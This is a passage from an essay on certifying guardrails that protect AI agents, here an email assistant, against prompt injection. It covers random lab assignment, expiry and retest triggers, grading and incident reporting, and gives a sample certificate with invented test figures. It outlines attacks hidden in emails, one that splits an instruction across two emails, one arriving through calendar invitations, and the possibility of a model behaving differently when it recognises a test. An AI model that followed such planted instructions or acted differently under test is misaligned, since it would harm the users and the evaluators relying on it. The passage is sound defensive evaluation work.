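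Independent testing adds cost, but a scheme can limit that cost by repeating only some evaluations. If an evaluation costs $60,000 and a second laboratory repeats one in ten, the average cost rises by only $6,000. Neither vendors nor laboratories would know which evaluations the scheme would repeat. Fees could also depend on a vendor's sales, so that small companies can afford to apply.

The bigger danger is a shortage of staff. Mitch and colleagues report that FedRAMP took so long to approve cloud services that some agencies used ones it had not authorised. The office that enforces health-privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while its caseload grew. A strict guardrail scheme with too few testers could likewise push customers towards untested products.

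A vendor that dislikes its assigned laboratory could also leave a voluntary scheme for an easier one, as vendors can under Common Criteria. The American electricity industry had voluntary reliability standards for years, but some companies didn't fully follow them until Congress made enforcement possible in 2005. Randomly assigning laboratories to test guardrails would probably need similar backing, either from a law or from large buyers that accept only certificates issued this way.

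### Expiry dates and retest triggers

Every certificate should have an expiry date, but a date alone isn't enough, because a customer may change the agent's model the day after the test. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) finds that documents governing AI are valid forever by default. It recommends borrowing from DO-330, an aviation standard for the software tools engineers use to build aircraft systems. DO-330 defines which changes require a tool to qualify again, and the applicant has to prove that a change is harmless.

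A guardrail vendor could probably show that a new colour scheme for its dashboard does not affect security. Showing this for a retrained classifier would be much harder, so the classifier should be tested again.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. Its certificate names the exact code, the model version and the version of the formal business description used in the tests, and a change to any of these voids it. This rule is simple to apply, but it would bring back the patch dilemma, because even an urgent repair would void the certificate. The EU's Common Criteria scheme lets vendors release some patches under a procedure that the laboratory has already evaluated, and a guardrail scheme could do the same for small repairs to an exact rule.

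Another idea is to lower confidence in a certificate as it ages. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) multiplies an agent's tested robustness by e^(−λt), where t is the time since certification and λ sets how fast the value falls. If λ is chosen so that the score halves every six months, a score of 100 falls to 71 after three months, 50 after six and 25 after a year. The score falls fastest at the start, losing 29 points in the first three months and 21 in the next three. The paper mistakenly describes the decline as slow at first and then faster.

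A real guardrail may work well for months and then fail overnight when someone publishes a wording that gets past it. A buyer would therefore learn more from the date and result of the latest test than from a score that a formula lowers smoothly over time.

The same paper's proposal for random spot checks is more useful. If a scheme gives each product a 10% chance of being checked every month, the product has a 72% chance of at least one check in a year (1 − 0.9^12), and its vendor can't prepare for a known date. AIUC-1 guarantees more frequent checks by testing quarterly, and a scheme could add random checks between those tests.

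*Certifying Ghosts*, which discusses the EU's Cyber Resilience Act on the security of digital products, goes further. It proposes replacing the dated certificate with certification that an AI agent continuously attacks the product and helps to repair it. This would reduce the delay, but a buyer could learn that the guardrail is attacked every day without learning how often the attacks succeed. The scheme would need to publish those results as well.

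### A scope that the system can check

An administrator shouldn't need to compare a running system with a 50-page document to find out whether a certificate still applies. Patel suggests publishing the evaluated configuration in a form that software can read. Some vendors of Common Criteria products already supply tools that check the configuration. FedRAMP also uses a machine-readable format, OSCAL, for security plans and assessment results, according to *From Mandate to Maybe*.

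For the email assistant, the file would list the guardrail's version, the agent's model, the prompt, the tools, the permissions and the approval settings. The assistant's software would compare the file with its own settings every day. If an administrator turned off approvals for new recipients, the dashboard would show "Outside certificate: approvals disabled."

This would cost little to build, but the check can only catch changes that the software can observe. A customer who rents a model over the internet sees only its name and not its weights, so the provider could change the model without changing the name. The provider would have to publish a version number for every change, and customers would have to trust it. An attacker who controls the assistant's software could also fake the result. The check is best suited to catching honest changes, which are probably much more common than deceptive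 ones.

Patel also doubts whether buyers who now look only for the word "certified" would read a more detailed certificate. Procurement software could do some of the checking for them, for example by rejecting any certificate that doesn't cover the tools they plan to use.

### Grades instead of a single pass

A pass-or-fail certificate doesn't distinguish a guardrail that barely met the standard from one that far exceeded it. Grades can show the difference, but only if they are reliable. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) tested a grading system that awards each release of an agent between 0 and 7 stripes. Language models rate 40 capabilities, such as whether the agent protects secrets, and separately record how strong the evidence is, from documentation up to independent testing. Fixed rules then turn the ratings into a number of stripes.

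The researchers applied this system to 30 public agents using only their code and documentation. An agent can't earn more than two stripes without evidence from actual runs, so none did. Seventeen received one stripe and one received two. For the other 12, the level was "undetermined" because the judges hadn't seen the files they needed. Schemes should also report "undetermined", rather than a pass or a fail, when the evidence doesn't settle the result.

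The grades depended on which evidence the judges saw. When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but when the researchers changed the selection of evidence, only 11 of 22 did. A vendor that chooses what to show the judges could therefore change its own grade. Naik and colleagues say they have not yet validated the levels, and they revised the rules after seeing the first results.

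A guardrail certificate should therefore report measured rates for each kind of attack before any overall grade. If a scheme adds a grade for convenience, it should also specify which evidence the laboratory must examine.

### Incident reports and the power to withdraw

Even a good test will miss some attacks, so a scheme's operators need to learn about failures in use. They could require vendors to report serious incidents within, say, three days, and let customers and researchers report them too. Vendors have a reason to hide incidents, because those that report them will seem to have worse products. The penalty for hiding an incident should therefore be larger than the harm to the vendor from reporting it.

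Withdrawing a certificate is the strongest penalty, but it also hurts customers who rely on the product, so certifiers with no other penalty may hesitate to use it. RAND's proposed regimes start with a plan to correct the fault, followed by suspension and then withdrawal. A guardrail scheme could suspend only the affected claim. If someone finds a way past the guardrail through calendar invitations, the certificate could stay valid for an assistant without a calendar tool.

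Reports also help a scheme find faults in its own tests. In the card-payment industry, companies prove their security partly through automated scans, but independent researchers found that some scanners missed known vulnerabilities. Some companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses. If several certified guardrails fail in the same way, the scheme should retest the others and check whether its laboratories used a faulty test scenario.

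### Comparable tests or tests that fit one customer?

One set of test results can't fully serve both a buyer who wants to compare ten guardrails and one who wants to protect a single office. The comparison requires running the same tests with the same agent on every guardrail, while the office needs tests with its own agent, tools and permissions.

Mitch and colleagues describe a similar problem with physical security. A rule that every site holding dangerous chemicals must have a fence is easy to check and makes sites comparable. But a university that keeps its chemicals in one building on an open campus would do better to control who enters that building than to fence the campus. Flexible rules allow this, but an inspector has to judge whether the university's plan is good enough, and smaller organisations may lack the expertise to write such a plan. Small health-care providers had this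 difficulty with the risk assessments that privacy rules required.

A guardrail scheme could split testing between the laboratory and the customer. The laboratory would test every product with the same few reference agents, and the results would appear on the certificate. The scheme would also supply a smaller kit of scenarios for customers to run on their own systems. Customers couldn't compare their results with each other's, but a large drop from the reference result would be a warning that the certificate is a poor guide to how the product performs on that customer's systems.

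### A sample certificate

The following one-page certificate applies these choices to a guardrail for the email assistant. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Of new attacks of the tested kinds that work without the guardrail, fewer than 5% succeed with it (95% confidence), provided that the user refuses every malicious approval request |
| Guardrail | Version 4.2, with a classifier for incoming email and an exact rule for outgoing email; blocks email if either one crashes |
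| Agent | Model A, version 3; tools to search, open and send email; one user's mailbox; user approval for new recipients |
| Laboratory | Drawn by lot from four qualified laboratories and paid by the scheme |
| Public core | 400 exact tests of the outgoing rule, including crashes and very large inputs: all correct |
| Hidden attacks without the guardrail | 500 distinct scenarios, five runs each: 300 scenarios succeeded at least once |
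| The same 300 with the guardrail | 1,500 runs: 14 succeeded, in 6 different scenarios (2.0% of scenarios, upper bound 3.9%) |
| How it stopped the other 294 | 254 automatically, 40 by asking the user, with the tester always refusing |
| Adaptive testing | Two testers, ten working days each: one successful attack, found on day eight, which split the instruction between two emails; not fixed in this version |
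| False positives | 9 of 3,000 ordinary incoming emails blocked (0.3%, upper bound 0.5%); 14 of 200 legitimate but risky-looking requests blocked (7%, upper bound 11%) |
| Not tested | Attachments, images, languages other than English, shared mailboxes, calendar tools, and whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| Expiry | Six months after issue |
| Retest triggers | A change to the model, prompt, tools, permissions or approval settings; a retrained classifier; a newly published attack that works |
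| Current status | A public page with the latest test results, incidents and any suspension |

The certificate bases its claim on the 300 scenarios because five runs of one scenario are not five independent attacks. The vendor would probably prefer to advertise that attacks succeeded in only 14 of 1,500 runs, or 0.9%. The bound of 3.9% applies to new attacks of the same kinds, but not to an attacker who keeps adjusting the wording. The successful attack on day eight is better evidence of the risk from such an attacker.

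The claim also depends heavily on how users respond to approval requests. If they approved half of the 40 malicious requests, another 20 attacks would succeed, making 26 of 300, or 8.7%. A customer whose staff approve most requests without reading them should therefore expect worse protection than the headline figure indicates.

The daily effect of false positives is easier to estimate. An office that receives 2,000 legitimate emails a day would lose about six, perhaps as many as ten. A law firm might find that unacceptable even if it were happy with the protection.

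### What happens when the model changes?

Suppose the customer replaces Model A with the cheaper Model B and changes nothing else. The daily check shows that the assistant is outside its certificate, but the laboratory doesn't have to start again from nothing:

| Result | Still valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 400 exact tests of the outgoing rule | Yes, if Model B's tool calls have the same format | The rule checks the call, whichever model made it |
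| Ordinary incoming emails blocked | Yes | The classifier examines each email before the model receives it |
| Risky-looking requests blocked | No | Model B may carry out the same request with different tool calls |
| Hidden attacks that succeeded | No | Model B may follow instructions that Model A ignored |
| The adaptive attack from day eight | Yes, as a warning | The guardrail still has the weakness, though Model B may react differently |
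| No other adaptive attack found | No | The testers were attacking an assistant that used Model A |

The laboratory repeats the hidden attacks on Model B. Without the guardrail, Model B follows the hidden instructions in 450 of the 500 scenarios, compared with 300 for Model A. With the same guardrail on, 18 of those 450 attacks succeed, or 4.0%. The upper bound is 5.9%, so the claim of "fewer than 5%" no longer holds at 95% confidence. Across all 500 scenarios, the attack success rate has tripled from 1.2% to 3.6%.

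This retest takes 4,750 runs, 2,500 without the guardrail and 2,250 with it. If each run takes two minutes and the laboratory does ten at once, it would finish in about 16 hours. The adaptive testing would take another two weeks. The scheme could therefore publish the automated results as provisional within days and add the adaptive results later.

In this example, the provisional results would arrive in time to influence the customer's decision. The customer could go back to Model A, or keep Model B and remove the assistant's permission to send email until the vendor improves the guardrail. Requiring approval for every outgoing message would be less disruptive, but it would protect the office only if people read what they approve.
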